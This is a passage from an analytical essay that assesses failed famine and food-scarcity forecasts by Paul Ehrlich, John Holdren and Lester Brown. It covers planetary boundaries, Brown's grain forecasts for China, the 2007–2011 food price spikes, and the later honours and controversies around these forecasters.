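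Critics have gone further and questioned whether such boundaries exist. In 2012 Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist argued that six of the nine processes have no global tipping point. Nitrogen runoff from a farm, for instance, kills fish in a local lake or bay, so the right limit depends on the place. José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm made a similar objection about biodiversity in 2018, and feared that a "safe" limit would encourage governments to tolerate losses up to it.

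Richardson and colleagues reply that a boundary marks where risk begins to rise and was never meant to predict a sudden shift. They acknowledge that no theory yet explains when rising risk becomes very high. Their reply answers the objection about tipping points, but it also limits what anyone can conclude from the crossing of a boundary. By their own estimate, people crossed the boundary for plant growth in the late nineteenth century. Since then, the world's population has grown about fivefold and life expectancy has more than doubled.

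Farming is largely responsible for crossing several of the planetary boundaries. Farmers used synthetic nitrogen to feed the growing population, and nitrogen is now at more than two and a half times its limit. Dieter Gerten and colleagues calculated in 2020 that if farmers kept to four of the boundaries without changing how they worked, they could feed only 3.4 billion people. If farmers moved crops, water and fertiliser to where they do least harm, and people wasted less food and ate less meat, 10.2 billion could eat adequately within the same limits. On these figures, the Green Revolution caused a lot of environmental damage, but returning within the limits would not require billions of people to starve.

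### Why welfare rose while ecosystems declined

If damage to nature harms people, one might expect them to have become worse off. In 2005 the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a large study organised through the UN, found that 15 of the 24 benefits it examined, such as clean water and wild fish, were in decline. Over the same decades people were living longer, earning more and eating better. Ciara Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues called this the environmentalist's paradox in 2010 and tested four explanations:

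- People are not really better off, and the usual statistics miss what they have lost.
- Food matters most to welfare, and food production rose while other benefits of nature declined.
- Technology has made people less dependent on nature.
- The harm is real but takes time to arrive.

They rejected the first explanation because several independent measures of welfare had improved. The second had the strongest evidence. They found some support for the other two, but could not say how long a delay might last or how far technology could replace what nature provides.

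Simon would have chosen the explanation from technology. The Ehrlichs need the one about delay, which extends their timing defence to the whole environment. Ehrlich put it well in a line that Population Connection (2026) printed after his death: people had not solved the population problem but "financed it with a credit card issued by the atmosphere". The delay is well understood for carbon dioxide, because the gas stays in the air for centuries and the oceans warm slowly. The footprint gives no comparable reason to expect a delay of any particular length. Global Footprint Network's *Past Earth Overshoot Days* dates global overshoot from 1973, and in the more than fifty years of overshoot since then, people's diets have improved on average.

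Computer models had produced a similar change in the predicted cause of disaster in 1972. *Ecological limits*, a review of the philosophy of such limits, says that *The Limits to Growth* first projected a collapse caused by running out of minerals and fuels. When Donella Meadows and her co-authors doubled the assumed resources, the model still collapsed, but from pollution. A sceptic may distrust a theory that predicts disaster whatever one changes, but Meadows and her colleagues published both results together, before anyone knew whether resources would run short.

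### When is a change of measure justified?

Scientists often have good reason to change what they measure, and a forecaster who discovers a greater danger should say so. But a forecaster can also change the measure because the old one showed the forecast was wrong. To tell these cases apart, it helps to check whether the forecaster named the new measure before the old forecast failed, whether the new measure predicts verifiable harm to people, and whether the forecaster withdrew the old forecast.

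Ehrlich did fairly well at naming the measure in advance. He wrote about carbon dioxide in 1968 and again with Holdren in 1971, long before the deadline for the famines had passed, so he did not make up the concern later to explain why India had not starved. But he never told readers in 1968 to judge *The Population Bomb* by carbon dioxide levels, and his case for cutting off food aid rested on famine. Other people introduced the ecological footprint and planetary boundaries decades later.

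Climate scientists make predictions about harm to people that others can check, but some other measures do not allow this. Chuang Zhao and colleagues estimated in 2017 that each degree of warming would cut the world's wheat yields by about 6 percent and its maize yields by about 7 percent if farmers did nothing to adapt. Such losses would hurt poor people badly, though cereal yields have lately been rising by 6 percent about every five years. The footprint does not predict how many people will go hungry or fall ill at 1.73 Earths, and crossing a planetary boundary indicates greater risk, but not how much harm will follow or when. The Ehrlichs' "collapse" would certainly harm people, but they gave no date for it and no measure of how far it had gone.

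The best argument that the change was justified is that Ehrlich's main theory was always about the damage a growing, richer population does to the environment it depends on. On this view, famine was the consequence he happened to stress, and his prediction failed because farmers raised their yields faster than he expected. The damage continued, much of it caused by the methods that raised those yields. Thousands of scientists with no stake in his reputation now measure that damage and find it alarming. He would have been foolish to keep talking about famine in India when global warming was the larger danger.

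The shift from famine to ecological footprints and planetary boundaries can be seen as an escape from refutation. Readers in 1968 were asked to believe and act on a famine forecast that they could test by 1980, but nobody can say what would count against "a global collapse appears likely". Each change of measure also made the theory harder to refute. Rising human welfare should have counted against the theory, but it was treated as another sign of an ecological debt to come.

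The Ehrlichs could have answered much of this by withdrawing the famine forecast and defending their environmental warnings separately. Their concessions in 2009 came close to doing this, but four years later they asked whether they had really been wrong about food. The environmental warnings deserve attention on their own evidence, much of which is strong, but they don't vindicate the forecast of mass starvation. Carbon dioxide could have risen just as it did whether or not anyone starved in the 1970s.

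## Lester Brown's repeated warnings and the food price spikes of 2007–2011

While the Ehrlichs shifted their focus from famine to the state of the planet, the American farm economist Lester Brown kept forecasting food shortages. For about forty years, he made new forecasts with newer data and rarely defended the ones that had been wrong. When food prices soared in 2008 and again in 2011, he and several others concluded that the shortage had arrived.

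Brown began his career at the US Department of Agriculture. In 1965 he said that the food problem of poor countries might be "one of the most nearly insoluble problems facing man", a line Ronald Bailey quotes in Reason's *Never Right, But Never in Doubt*. The new seeds changed his mind. Ehrlich quoted his hopeful view in 1968 and then set it aside. In *Seeds of Change* (1970), Brown compared what the seeds could do for poor countries with what the steam engine had done for Europe.

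His optimism did not last. In 1972 the Soviet Union quietly bought up wheat after a poor harvest, and world prices more than doubled. Two years later Brown founded the Worldwatch Institute, which the Wilson Center's *Lester Brown* describes as the first research institute devoted to global environmental issues. In 2001 he founded the Earth Policy Institute, which closed when he retired in 2015.

### Four decades of forecasts

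Bailey collected Brown's forecasts up to 1997 to discredit him. The later forecasts come from Brown's book *Outgrowing the Earth* (Earth Policy Institute, 2005) and three of his articles, *Could Food Shortages Bring Down Civilization?* (Scientific American, 2009), *The New Geopolitics of Food* (2011) and *Can the World Feed China?* (2014).

| Year | What Brown forecast | Deadline | What happened |
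|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | "chronic scarcities and rising prices" | None | Wheat cost over three-quarters less by 2000, after inflation |
| 1981 | Food insecurity "is increasing" | None | The share of people who were hungry kept falling |
| 1989 | Population growth "is exceeding the farmer's ability to keep up" | None | Grain per person slipped until the early 2000s, then reached new highs |
| 1995 | China will import 207 to 369 million tonnes of grain a year | 2030 | It imported 26 million in 2025, not counting soybeans |
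| 1997 | Food scarcity will be "the defining issue of the new era" | None | Grain became cheaper until about 2000 |
| 2005 | China's harvest is unlikely to rise consistently | "anytime soon" | It rose every year from 2004 to 2015 |
| 2009 | The rise in grain prices is unlikely to reverse | None | Food prices had already fallen by about a third, and after a second spike they fell again |
| 2011 | "Scarcity is the new norm" | None | Food prices fell 30 percent by 2016 |
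| 2014 | Chinese imports will cause "a worldwide rise in food prices" | None | Food prices fell by a fifth in two years |

Only Brown's China forecast had a firm date, so nobody could prove his other warnings of shortage false. People could still compare those warnings with trends in prices and hunger, which mostly went the other way. In May 1998, according to Farmers Weekly's *Forecasts of world food surpluses are wrong* (1998), he told a conference that FAO and the World Bank were mistaken to expect food surpluses. Grain prices kept falling for about two more years.

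Brown had better evidence for his warnings in 1989. Grain output per person had peaked in the mid-1980s and would drift down for almost twenty years. But for much of that time American and European governments were paying farmers to leave land idle, and after 1990 the former Soviet countries cut their herds and needed less feed. Farmers could have grown more grain if there had been more demand for it.

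Bailey also accuses Brown of understating how much grain the world had in store. He cites a tally by the Population Research Institute, an anti-abortion group, of the figures Brown gave for 1974. Brown wrote that year that stocks would last 26 days. He raised his 1974 figure to 33 days in 1975, 40 in 1981 and 61 in 1988. Statisticians revise such numbers as governments report more data, so the early ones need not have been dishonest. But Brown also later raised his figures for 1976 and 1980, which was a reason to discount his next alarming one. In 2009 he described stocks of 62 days as "a near record low".

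### The forecast for China

Brown made his dated forecast in a 1994 magazine article and a book the next year, and explained it in *Who Will Feed China?* in E Magazine. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were already crowded when they industrialised. As people there grew richer, they ate more meat and eggs, which take several kilos of grain per kilo to produce, while factories, houses and roads spread over the fields. Japan lost 52 percent of its grain area, South Korea 46 percent and Taiwan 42 percent. By 1994 the three together imported 71 percent of their grain.

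China had 0.08 hectares of grainland per person in 1990, the same as Japan had in 1950, and by Brown's figures it was losing 1.4 percent of that land a year. He later named the pattern the Japan syndrome. In Earth Policy Institute's *Pushing Beyond the Earth's Limits*, he called soaring imports its "inevitable result".

He expected China's harvest to fall by a fifth, from about 340 million tonnes to 272 million, and its population to reach about 1.6 billion by 2030. If people went on using 300 kilograms of grain each, including animal feed, China would have to import (in millions of tonnes)

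1,600 × 0.30 − 272 = 208.

If they used 400 kilograms, as people in Taiwan did, it would have to import

1,600 × 0.40 − 272 = 368.

Brown's published estimates of China's future grain imports ranged from 207 to 369 million tonnes a year. USDA, his former department, compared this range with an estimate of 45 million from China's Academy of Science. World grain exports were then about 200 million tonnes a year, so Brown expected Chinese buyers to outbid the world's poor.

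Brown's warning seemed to be coming true in 1995. In "China's food problem: the massive imports begin", he reported that China had gone within a year from net grain exports of 8 million tonnes to net imports of 16 million. Two years later, it was a net exporter again. Lohmar and Gale (2008), two economists at the US Department of Agriculture, reversed the title of Brown's book *Who Will Feed China?* in *Who Will China Feed?*

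In a 1996 review, ChinaFile's *Is There Enough Chinese Food?*, the geographer Vaclav Smil had explained why this might happen. He took the concern about China's food seriously but thought Brown had used evidence selectively. Satellite images and surveys showed that China had at least 120 million hectares of cropland, while the government reported 95 million. True yields were therefore lower than the official ones, which left more room to raise them. Farmers wasted about two-thirds of their irrigation water because it cost them so little. About 15 percent of the grain crop was lost between field and kitchen, and pigs took twice as long to fatten as American ones.

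In 2025, the latest full year, China harvested 660 million tonnes of cereals, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Bulletin on the National Grain Production in 2025* (2025). That includes 209 million tonnes of unmilled rice, which loses roughly 30 percent of its weight in milling. Brown counted milled rice, so the comparable figure is about 598 million tonnes. SunSirs' *China's Agricultural Import and Export Performance in 2025* (2026) reprints the agriculture ministry's import figure.

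| | Brown's forecast for 2030 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.6 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Harvest (million tonnes) | 272 | 598 |
| Grain used per person | 300 to 400 kg | About 440 kg |
| Total grain used (million tonnes) | 480 to 640 | About 620 |
| Imports without soybeans (million tonnes) | 207 to 369 | 26 |

Brown correctly predicted that China's demand for grain would grow. The country now uses more grain per person than he assumed even in his richer scenario, and its total use is close to his upper estimate. But he expected the harvest to shrink, and it rose by about three-quarters. Imports vary from year to year. They were nearly twice as large in 2024 and reached a record of about 65 million tonnes in 2021, which is still less than a third of his lower import forecast.

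Some critics have misdescribed Brown's forecast about China. Motegi (2008), in *China, Japan and World Food Insecurity*, writes that "the predicted famine did not occur", but Brown had written that averting starvation was not China's immediate challenge. He feared that China's food purchases would starve people elsewhere.

### Counting soybeans

Brown doesn't count soybeans as grain, although the Chinese government does. In 1995 China grew 14 million tonnes of soybeans and used the same amount. By 2011 it still grew 14 million but used 70 million, mostly as feed for pigs and poultry, according to Global Issues' *China's Rising Soybean Consumption Reshaping Western Agriculture* (2013). S&P Global reports that China imported a record 112 million tonnes in 2025, nearly three-quarters of it from Brazil. With soybeans included, China's grain imports that year were just over 140 million tonnes,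 according to SunSirs' *Analysis of China's Grain Imports by Country for January-December 2025* (2026). That is about two-thirds of the low end of Brown's range.

A defender of Brown can make the point more strongly by counting the land China would need to replace its soybean imports. Chinese farmers harvest about 2 tonnes of soybeans per hectare, so they would need 55 million hectares. They plant 119 million hectares with grain. China could not have grown all its own soybeans and stayed self-sufficient in wheat, rice and maize. Brown had seen in 1994 that the country was short of land.

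He also expected the rest of the world to be unable to meet the demand, and this part of the forecast failed. Hansen and Wingender found in *The Other China Shock* that farmers elsewhere supplied China by ploughing more land, and that consumers did not face the soaring prices that Brown had warned would hurt poor families. The world's cropland was 7 percent larger in 2020 than in 1995, and they attribute the whole increase to Chinese demand. They also estimate that this demand caused one-third to two-thirds of global deforestation since 1995.

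Brown renewed the warning in 2014, when China was about to import 22 million tonnes of grain in a year. He calculated that it would need another 240 million tonnes of feed if its people came to eat as much meat as Americans. In 2025, imports were only slightly above 22 million tonnes. The following summer, China's early-season grain harvest passed 150 million tonnes for the first time, according to Xinhua's *China's early rice output holds steady in 2026* (2026). Soybean purchases remained very large, at 11.9 million tonnes in September, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Importações de soja da China caem 7,7% em setembro* (2026).

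### Did the warning change Chinese policy?

Brown replied in 2014 that the Chinese government had criticised him in public while it "began quietly reforming its agriculture", and that it adopted a policy of grain self-sufficiency after his article. His admirers agree. Ethical Markets' *Who Will Feed China?* quotes Lu Mai, an economist at a government think tank in Beijing, who said in 1998 that Brown seemed to have "guru status in high places".

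The case that Brown influenced Chinese grain policy is stronger than any made for Ehrlich's influence on birth rates, because Chinese officials answered Brown directly and within weeks. But Hansen and Wingender date the self-sufficiency policy to the 1960s, after the great famine, and say that the Communist Party reconfirmed it in response to his book. Beijing also had its own reasons for alarm, as grain prices in China had risen 60 percent in the year to October 1994. Brown probably strengthened an existing policy, though nobody can say how much more grain China grew as a result.

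The reply also contradicts part of Brown's theory. He had argued from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan that a crowded country's harvest falls as it industrialises, almost whatever its government does. If officials in Beijing could raise the harvest by three-quarters once they were worried enough, the fall was not inevitable. Brown noted that some of the early gains came from ploughing fragile grassland and overpumping aquifers. That supports a warning about soil and water rather than his original forecast.

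### How far food prices rose

FAO's food price index tracks the export prices of cereals, vegetable oils, meat, dairy products and sugar, with the average for 2014–16 set at 100. The right-hand column shows the index adjusted for American consumer prices.

| Year | FAO index | In 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 73 | 116 |
| 2008 | 118 | 176 |
| 2009 | 92 | 138 |
| 2011 | 132 | 189 |
| 2016 | 92 | 123 |
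| 2022 | 145 | 159 |
| 2025 | 127 | 127 |

The prices of individual crops moved faster than the yearly averages suggest. Thai rice sold for less than $400 a tonne in January 2008 and for more than $900 in April. Brown pointed out that when wheat rose by 75 percent, an American might pay ten cents more for a loaf, but the poorest 2 billion people spent 50 to 70 percent of their income on food, and some of them had to drop a meal. People rioted in dozens of countries, and in April 2008 Haiti's prime minister lost his job over the price of rice.

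### What caused the spikes

Economists largely agree on the list of causes but not on how much each contributed. By Brown's figures, American distilleries turned 16 million tonnes of grain into ethanol in 2000 and 126 million in 2010, out of a harvest of nearly 400 million. Government mandates and subsidies encouraged much of this. Michael Roberts and Wolfram Schlenker estimated in 2013 that the American mandate took about 5 percent of the world's calories from maize, wheat, rice and soybeans. They also found that farmers and buyers respond only weakly to prices. When prices rise by 1 percent, supply grows by roughly 0.1 percent and consumption falls by roughly 0.06 percent. To free up 5 percent of the calories, prices must therefore rise by about

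5 / (0.10 + 0.06) ≈ 31 percent,

or about 20 percent if one allows for the leftover mash that distilleries sell as animal feed.

In 2008, Donald Mitchell of the World Bank attributed 25 to 30 percent of the rise in food prices since 2002 to expensive energy and a weak dollar, and most of the rest to biofuels and developments he linked to them, including low stocks, speculation and export bans. In a World Bank paper two years later, John Baffes and Tassos Haniotis concluded that biofuels had mattered less than people first thought and that energy prices had mattered more. Oil rose from about $55 a barrel in early 2007 to more than $140 in July 2008, which made fertiliser, diesel and shipping more expensive and ethanol more profitable.

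When warehouses are full, traders can sell stored grain after a bad harvest and prices hardly move. In 2008 they had little to sell, and Australia had just had two years of drought. In 2010 a heat wave cut Russia's harvest by nearly 40 percent, and Russia then banned wheat exports.

Export bans affected rice the most. The price of rice more than doubled in a season when the world harvested a record crop. India and Vietnam restricted exports to protect their own consumers, importers such as the Philippines rushed to buy what was left, and households hoarded. Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated that governments shielding their own markets caused 45 percent of the rise in rice prices between 2005 and 2008, and almost 30 percent of the rise in wheat prices. Rice prices began to fall in May 2008, after word spread that Japan might sell rice from its stores, although Japan had shipped almost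 none.

Brown also blamed rising demand from Asia's new middle classes. Derek Headey and Shenggen Fan, of the International Food Policy Research Institute, rejected this as a direct cause because China and India were growing nearly all their own cereals. Brown later wrote that China had a grain surplus in 2006 and exported 10 million tonnes. Brown's argument is more plausible for soybeans.

### Who claimed vindication

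In 2009 Brown called earlier food price shocks "event-driven" because a drought or failed monsoon pushed prices up and the next harvest usually brought them down. He called the new surge "trend-driven" and attributed it to population growth, richer diets, ethanol, falling water tables and rising temperatures. He counted the 1972 shock among the short-lived events, although in 1974 he had taken it for the beginning of chronic scarcity.

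Others were persuaded. Monthly Review, an American socialist magazine, wrote in 2009 that Brown's question about the fall of civilisation would have seemed "almost laughable" a few years earlier but would now surprise few people. That same year, the Ehrlichs published their claim that *The Population Bomb* was more important than ever. The second spike also convinced the investor Jeremy Grantham for a time.

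When food prices were high, Brown forecast that they would rise further. In January 2011 he warned that high prices were here to stay and would get worse, according to Foreign Policy Blogs' *Lester Brown* (2011). After drought ruined much of the American maize crop in 2012, he wrote that world food prices were "slated to climb higher", according to Evwind's *The New Geopolitics of Food Scarcity*. In May 2015, when food prices were in their fourth straight year of decline, he told an audience that the world was moving "from an age of surpluses to an age of scarcity", according to Carnegie Council's *Full Planet, Empty Plates* (2015).

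Parts of Brown's account were sound. He identified ethanol and export bans early, and Bailey, who agreed with him on little else, wanted governments to stop both. Brown was also right about Saudi Arabia, which had grown its own wheat for more than twenty years with ancient groundwater that rain does not replace. He wrote in 2011 that the country would soon import all its grain. This was a fairly safe forecast, since the government had announced in 2008 that it would stop buying wheat from its farmers, which it had done by 2016.

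### The billion hungry of 2009

FAO published the most alarming number of those years in June 2009, when it announced that 1.02 billion people were undernourished, about 100 million more than the year before. Its statisticians did not yet have surveys or food accounts for 2009, so they raised their latest estimate using a US government model of how high food prices and the financial crisis would affect what poor countries could buy.

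In 2012 FAO recalculated the whole series with better data and a new method, and estimated that 867 million people were undernourished in 2007–09. Its more recent estimates, which also use better information about diets in China, put the figure for 2010 at only about 600 million. FAO explained that incomes in several large Asian countries had kept growing through the crisis, and that governments there had shielded their consumers from much of the price rise. They did this partly through the export bans that hurt importers.

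Brown wrote in his 2012 book that the price rise of 2007–08 "left more people hungry than at any time in history", a passage reprinted in *Food*. The official figure supported this claim when he wrote it, but the revised series shows that more people were hungry in the early 1990s.

The spikes may have caused hardship that the revision does not reflect. FAO's measure estimates what people usually eat over a year, so it can miss a family that goes short of food for three months or sells a cow to buy rice. In Somalia, high food prices, drought and war combined in 2011 to cause a famine that killed about 250,000 people. An armed group also kept out much of the aid.

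### What a population-driven spike would look like

By Brown's count, the world had 80 million more people to feed each year. At the world average of about 320 kilograms of grain per person, they needed roughly 25 million more tonnes a year. American ethanol took an average of 11 million more tonnes a year between 2000 and 2010. Population growth therefore added more than twice as much to demand as American ethanol did, which is a fair starting point for a defense of Brown.

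But the world had been adding about 80 million people a year since the 1980s, and food became cheaper through most of that time. Steady population growth can leave the market with less to spare when something else goes wrong, but it cannot explain why prices jumped in 2007 and not in 1999, whereas ethanol, oil prices and export bans did change suddenly.

If population growth had been outrunning the food supply, prices should have climbed for many years and stayed high, and farmers should have been unable to respond. But farmers brought in a record grain harvest in 2008, as Brown acknowledged. Between 2011 and 2016, the world's population grew by more than 400 million, and food prices fell by 30 percent.

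The 2022 spike followed a similar course. Russia invaded Ukraine and blocked its ports, gas and fertiliser prices rose sharply, and India banned wheat exports. Food prices reached a record in dollars but stayed below the 2011 level after inflation, and they fell the next year although the war continued. The share of people who are hungry has also fallen since 2022.

The trends Brown described may have helped end the long decline in food prices, a less dramatic effect than scarcity. Food became cheaper from decade to decade for most of the twentieth century, but after inflation it cost about 10 percent more in 2025 than in 2006, before the first spike. Farmers are keeping up with demand, but their output no longer grows faster than demand, as it did in the 1980s and 1990s when Brown was warning of scarcity.

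## Why the forecasters kept their standing

Lester Brown's warnings of scarcity failed for decades, but he kept winning prizes. In 1986 he received a MacArthur Fellowship, a large American grant for exceptionally creative people. In 1994, the year he forecast that China would outbid the world's poor for grain, a Japanese foundation gave him its Blue Planet Prize for environmental work. John Holdren won a MacArthur Fellowship in 1981, and Paul Ehrlich won one in 1990. Julian Simon, who won the metals bet against both men in 1990, received no comparable prize.

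The missed forecasts hurt Ehrlich's reputation among many economists and journalists, who came to use his name as shorthand for false alarm. Ecologists and prize juries thought much better of him, and President Obama made Holdren his science adviser.

### What Ehrlich won his prizes for

Ehrlich had a distinguished scientific career apart from his forecasts. In a 1964 paper, he and the botanist Peter Raven tried to explain why related butterflies tend to eat related plants. They proposed that a plant with a newly evolved poison escapes most insects and can diversify into many species. Eventually some insect evolves a tolerance for the poison, and its descendants spread across those plants with few competitors. This idea, coevolution, gave a reason for many plant chemicals that biologists had been unable to explain. Dorling calls the paper Ehrlich's most important work, but adds that later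 researchers found other factors that matter more.

Ehrlich also spent decades catching, marking and releasing checkerspot butterflies at Jasper Ridge, a preserve on Stanford's land. He found that what looked like one population was three, whose numbers rose and fell separately. The finding mattered for conservation because a species that lives in scattered patches can vanish one patch at a time. It led to the Crafoord Prize, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives in fields without a Nobel. The academy cited his research on "the dynamics and genetics of fragmented populations" and on how their distribution affects their chances of survival, according to Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026).

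| Honour | Year | Given for |
|---|---|---|
| Member, US National Academy of Sciences | 1985 | Research |
| Crafoord Prize, with Edward O. Wilson | 1990 | Research on fragmented populations |
| Foreign member, Royal Society | 2012 | Research |
| MacArthur Fellowship | 1990 | Research and public warnings |
| John Muir Award, Sierra Club | 1980 | Conservation |
| UN Sasakawa Prize, with Anne Ehrlich | 1994 | Environmental work |
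| Heinz Award, with Anne Ehrlich | 1995 | Environmental work |
| Tyler Prize, with Anne Ehrlich | 1998 | Environmental work |
| Blue Planet Prize | 1999 | Environmental work |

The MacArthur Foundation's *About Paul's Work* (1990), a profile last updated in 2005, calls Paul Ehrlich "a pioneer in alerting the public to the problems of overpopulation" before praising his butterfly research. The environmental prizes had broad terms, so juries could count his research and his campaigning together. Kovarik (2026) writes in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* that people often honoured him for his "prophetic warnings".

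Every honour in the table except the Sierra Club's came after the early 1980s, Ehrlich's deadline for the famines. The juries could see that the forecast had failed, but they either thought the failure unimportant or thought other things outweighed it.

### "If I'm always wrong so is science"

CBS broadcast Ehrlich's *60 Minutes* interview on Sunday 1 January 2023. Woudhuysen (2023), in *Paul Ehrlich and the madness of climate alarmists*, asked why anyone still took him seriously. Some prominent academics also objected. Jeffrey Flier, a former dean of Harvard Medical School, called his famine predictions "monumentally wrong", according to The College Fix's *Stanford University’s Paul Ehrlich continues to think the world is going to*. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker was "stunned" that CBS had "softballed" the "always-wrong" Ehrlich, according to TheBlaze. (The reporter, Scott Pelley,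 had in fact told viewers that Ehrlich was wrong about famine.)

Ehrlich replied on Twitter on 3 January 2023. The Western Journal's *Infamous CBS Scare-Segment Ecologist Defends Self With Ludicrous Tweet* (2023) reproduces the message. He said the programme had brought out "the usual right-wing" and continued, "If I'm always wrong so is science, since my work is always peer-reviewed". He included *The Population Bomb* in that claim and said he had "gotten virtually every scientific honor". He added, "Sure I've made some mistakes, but no basic ones". The Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich’s Population Bomb* misdates both the broadcast and the reply to 2022.

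The reply is a fair answer to the words "always wrong", which are unjust to his work on butterflies, but it does not defend the famine forecast. In peer review, specialists judge whether a paper's evidence supports its conclusions. They cannot check whether a prediction will come true, and editors do not ask them to reassess it years later. *The Population Bomb* was also a mass-market paperback, drafted in about three weeks. Colleagues may have commented on the draft, but scientists would not call that peer review.

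FEE, a free-market think tank, disputed the claim that he had made no basic mistakes, arguing that his errors all ran in the same direction. Someone who always arrives five minutes late must have a slow clock or misjudge the journey, because random errors would sometimes make them early. This is a good argument about his food forecasts, but FEE goes too far in saying he never underestimated a crisis, since he had expected climate change to become a big problem only around 2100.

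Ehrlich could be more modest with a friendlier audience. In Stanford Woods Institute's *Paul R. Ehrlich reflects on six decades of science*, he says he would now give parts of the book "different emphasis", and that scientists who believe exactly what they said 50 years earlier must work in "a pretty dull area of science". He concedes less here than in his 2009 essay.

### John Holdren at the Senate

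Barack Obama chose Holdren, by then a Harvard professor known for his work on energy and climate, to direct the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Holdren appeared before a Senate committee on 12 February 2009. The Senate transcript shows that David Vitter, a Republican from Louisiana, used his ten minutes to ask about Holdren's old statements.

Vitter began with a 1971 article in which Holdren and Ehrlich had written that ecological catastrophe, if not nuclear war, "seems almost certain to overtake us before the end of the century". He asked whether that was a responsible prediction. Holdren replied that even at 26 he had had "the good sense to hedge" by saying "almost certain". He wanted to distinguish predictions from descriptions of "possibilities which we would like to avert", and said he had been trying to make people change direction. Vitter said he would call "seems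 almost certain" a prediction, and he was right, because the phrase claims much more than a possibility.

In his written answers, Holdren also argued that people disagreed about what counts as an ecological catastrophe, and that some would say several were already happening. His examples included the extinction of species at 100 to 1,000 times the natural rate and the decline of sharks and tuna to perhaps a tenth of their original numbers. He also said that the world had been "partly smart and partly lucky", and credited environmental laws and slower population growth with reducing the danger. These two arguments contradict each other if they refer to the same catastrophe, though he may have had different parts of it in mind.

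Vitter then said that in 1986 Holdren had predicted that global warming could kill a billion people by 2020. The figure comes from Ehrlich's book *The Machinery of Nature*, which reports Holdren as saying it is possible that famines caused by a changing climate "could kill as many as a billion people before the year 2020" (quoted in Watts Up With That?, *John ‘Halloween’ Holdren Remembered (exaggeration, failed prognostications should not be forgotten)*, 2026).

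Holdren said he would not have called this a prediction in 1986 and did not call it one now. He thought it unlikely but said it could happen if the climate crossed a tipping point and harvests collapsed. Vitter asked again at the end of his time, and Holdren said it was still a possibility. When Vitter changed "could" to "would" in a written question, Holdren corrected him.

The scenario defence works better here than it does for *The Population Bomb*, because Holdren said only that the deaths were possible. But by February 2009 only eleven years were left. A billion deaths in that time would have averaged about 90 million a year, when about 55 million people a year were dying from all causes. Holdren gave no probability, so the senators could not tell whether he meant one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

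He did give up two other figures. In 1973 he had written that 280 million Americans in 2040 would probably be too many, and by 2009 there were already 304 million. He told Vitter that nobody knew the ideal number and that he no longer thought it productive to look for one. He had also said in 2006 that the sea could rise by 13 feet by 2100, but he now put the upper limit at one to two metres (about 6.5 feet at most) because newer studies had lowered it. Scientists ordinarily correct estimates this way, and he found it easier to do with a recent number than with his 1971 prediction.

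Physics Today's *Space debris shadows stimulus passage, senate hearings* (2009) called Vitter's questions "the only friction in the hearing". The committee's Democratic chairman, Jay Rockefeller, closed the hearing by announcing that he and the committee's senior Republican, Kay Bailey Hutchison, would try to get Holdren confirmed by unanimous consent. According to AIP's *Senate Confirms Holdren as new OSTP Director* (2009), the Senate approved him on 19 March by voice vote, without debate. The vote came later than expected because Robert Menendez, a Democrat, had blocked the nomination to get attention for a dispute over Cuba, not because of Holdren's forecasts. Holdren stayed in the job until January 2017.

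His current views probably mattered more to the senators than his old ones. He told Rockefeller that policymakers should "bet with the odds" by following most of the scientists who had studied a question. On climate change, he agreed with the national academies.

### The dispute over "Ecoscience"

Holdren faced more criticism after he took office. In July 2009 conservative bloggers circulated passages from *Ecoscience*, a textbook of about 1,000 pages he and the Ehrlichs published in 1977. The television host Glenn Beck then said Holdren had "proposed forcing abortions and putting sterilants in the drinking water".

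Farley (2009), in *Glenn Beck claims science czar John Holdren proposed forced abortions*, checked the book for the fact-checking site PolitiFact and quoted it at length. Washington Examiner's *Obama’s science czar suggested compulsory abortion, sterilization* and Catholic News Agency (2009) quoted further passages. On compulsory measures, the book contains the following:

| Measure | What the Ehrlichs and Holdren wrote |
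|---|---|
| A drug in drinking water or food to cause sterility | No such drug existed, and the risk of side effects counted against using one |
| Compulsory abortion | The US Constitution could allow it if the population crisis became severe enough, but few people thought that it had |
| Compulsory contraceptive implants | A government could require them and let women remove them to have a child |
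| Births outside marriage | A government could insist on adoption, or even require pregnant single women to marry or have abortions |
| Compulsory sterilisation in India | Indira Gandhi's government "felt it had little other choice" |
| A "planetary regime" | It might decide the best population for the world and for each region |

They introduced the coercive proposals by saying that some countries "may ultimately have to resort to them" if birth rates did not fall quickly. They called compulsory limits on family size "an unpalatable idea", but warned that "the alternatives may be much more horrifying" and that people might begin to demand such limits in the 1980s. They preferred milder ways of encouraging small families, with contraception, abortion and sterilisation available to everyone, and called this "a far better choice".

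Holdren's office replied that the book had described a range of policies and preferred the noncoercive ones, and that he had "never been an advocate of compulsory abortions". It also pointed out that he was the third author. The Ehrlichs said they had never been "advocates" of the "Draconian" measures, which the book had "described — but not recommended".

PolitiFact gave Beck's claim its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire", and the quoted passages support that verdict. The book did not propose forced abortions for the United States, and it argued against putting drugs in the water. But the Washington Examiner's columnist, who had read the book, made a better case than Beck. He pointed out that its objections to the drug were practical and medical rather than moral, and that its suggestion about single mothers came with no reservations. PolitiFact was also wrong to say the book made clear that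 its authors did not support coercion. They hoped to avoid it but thought some countries might need it. They kept that option open because of the size of the crisis they expected, so if they exaggerated the crisis, they also exaggerated the need for coercion.

For Paul Ehrlich, "never" is also untrue. In *The Population Bomb* he had backed compulsory sterilisation for Indian fathers of three or more children.

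Holdren's spokesman, Rick Weiss, told Catholic News Agency that Holdren had made his opposition to coercion clear at his confirmation hearing. In the exchange Weiss quoted, Vitter asked whether "determining optimal population" was a proper role of government, and Holdren said no. That answer is reassuring, but Vitter did not mention *Ecoscience* or ask about compulsion in his ten minutes.

### The obituaries and the PNAS tribute

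After Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, his own university was kind to him. The Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences wrote that *The Population Bomb* had "predicted dire consequences" from population growth, without mentioning how the predictions turned out. His colleague Marcus Feldman praised his courage in "challenging accepted doctrines". But in June, Stanford Magazine reported that critics saw him as a "Chicken Little" who never acknowledged his errors.

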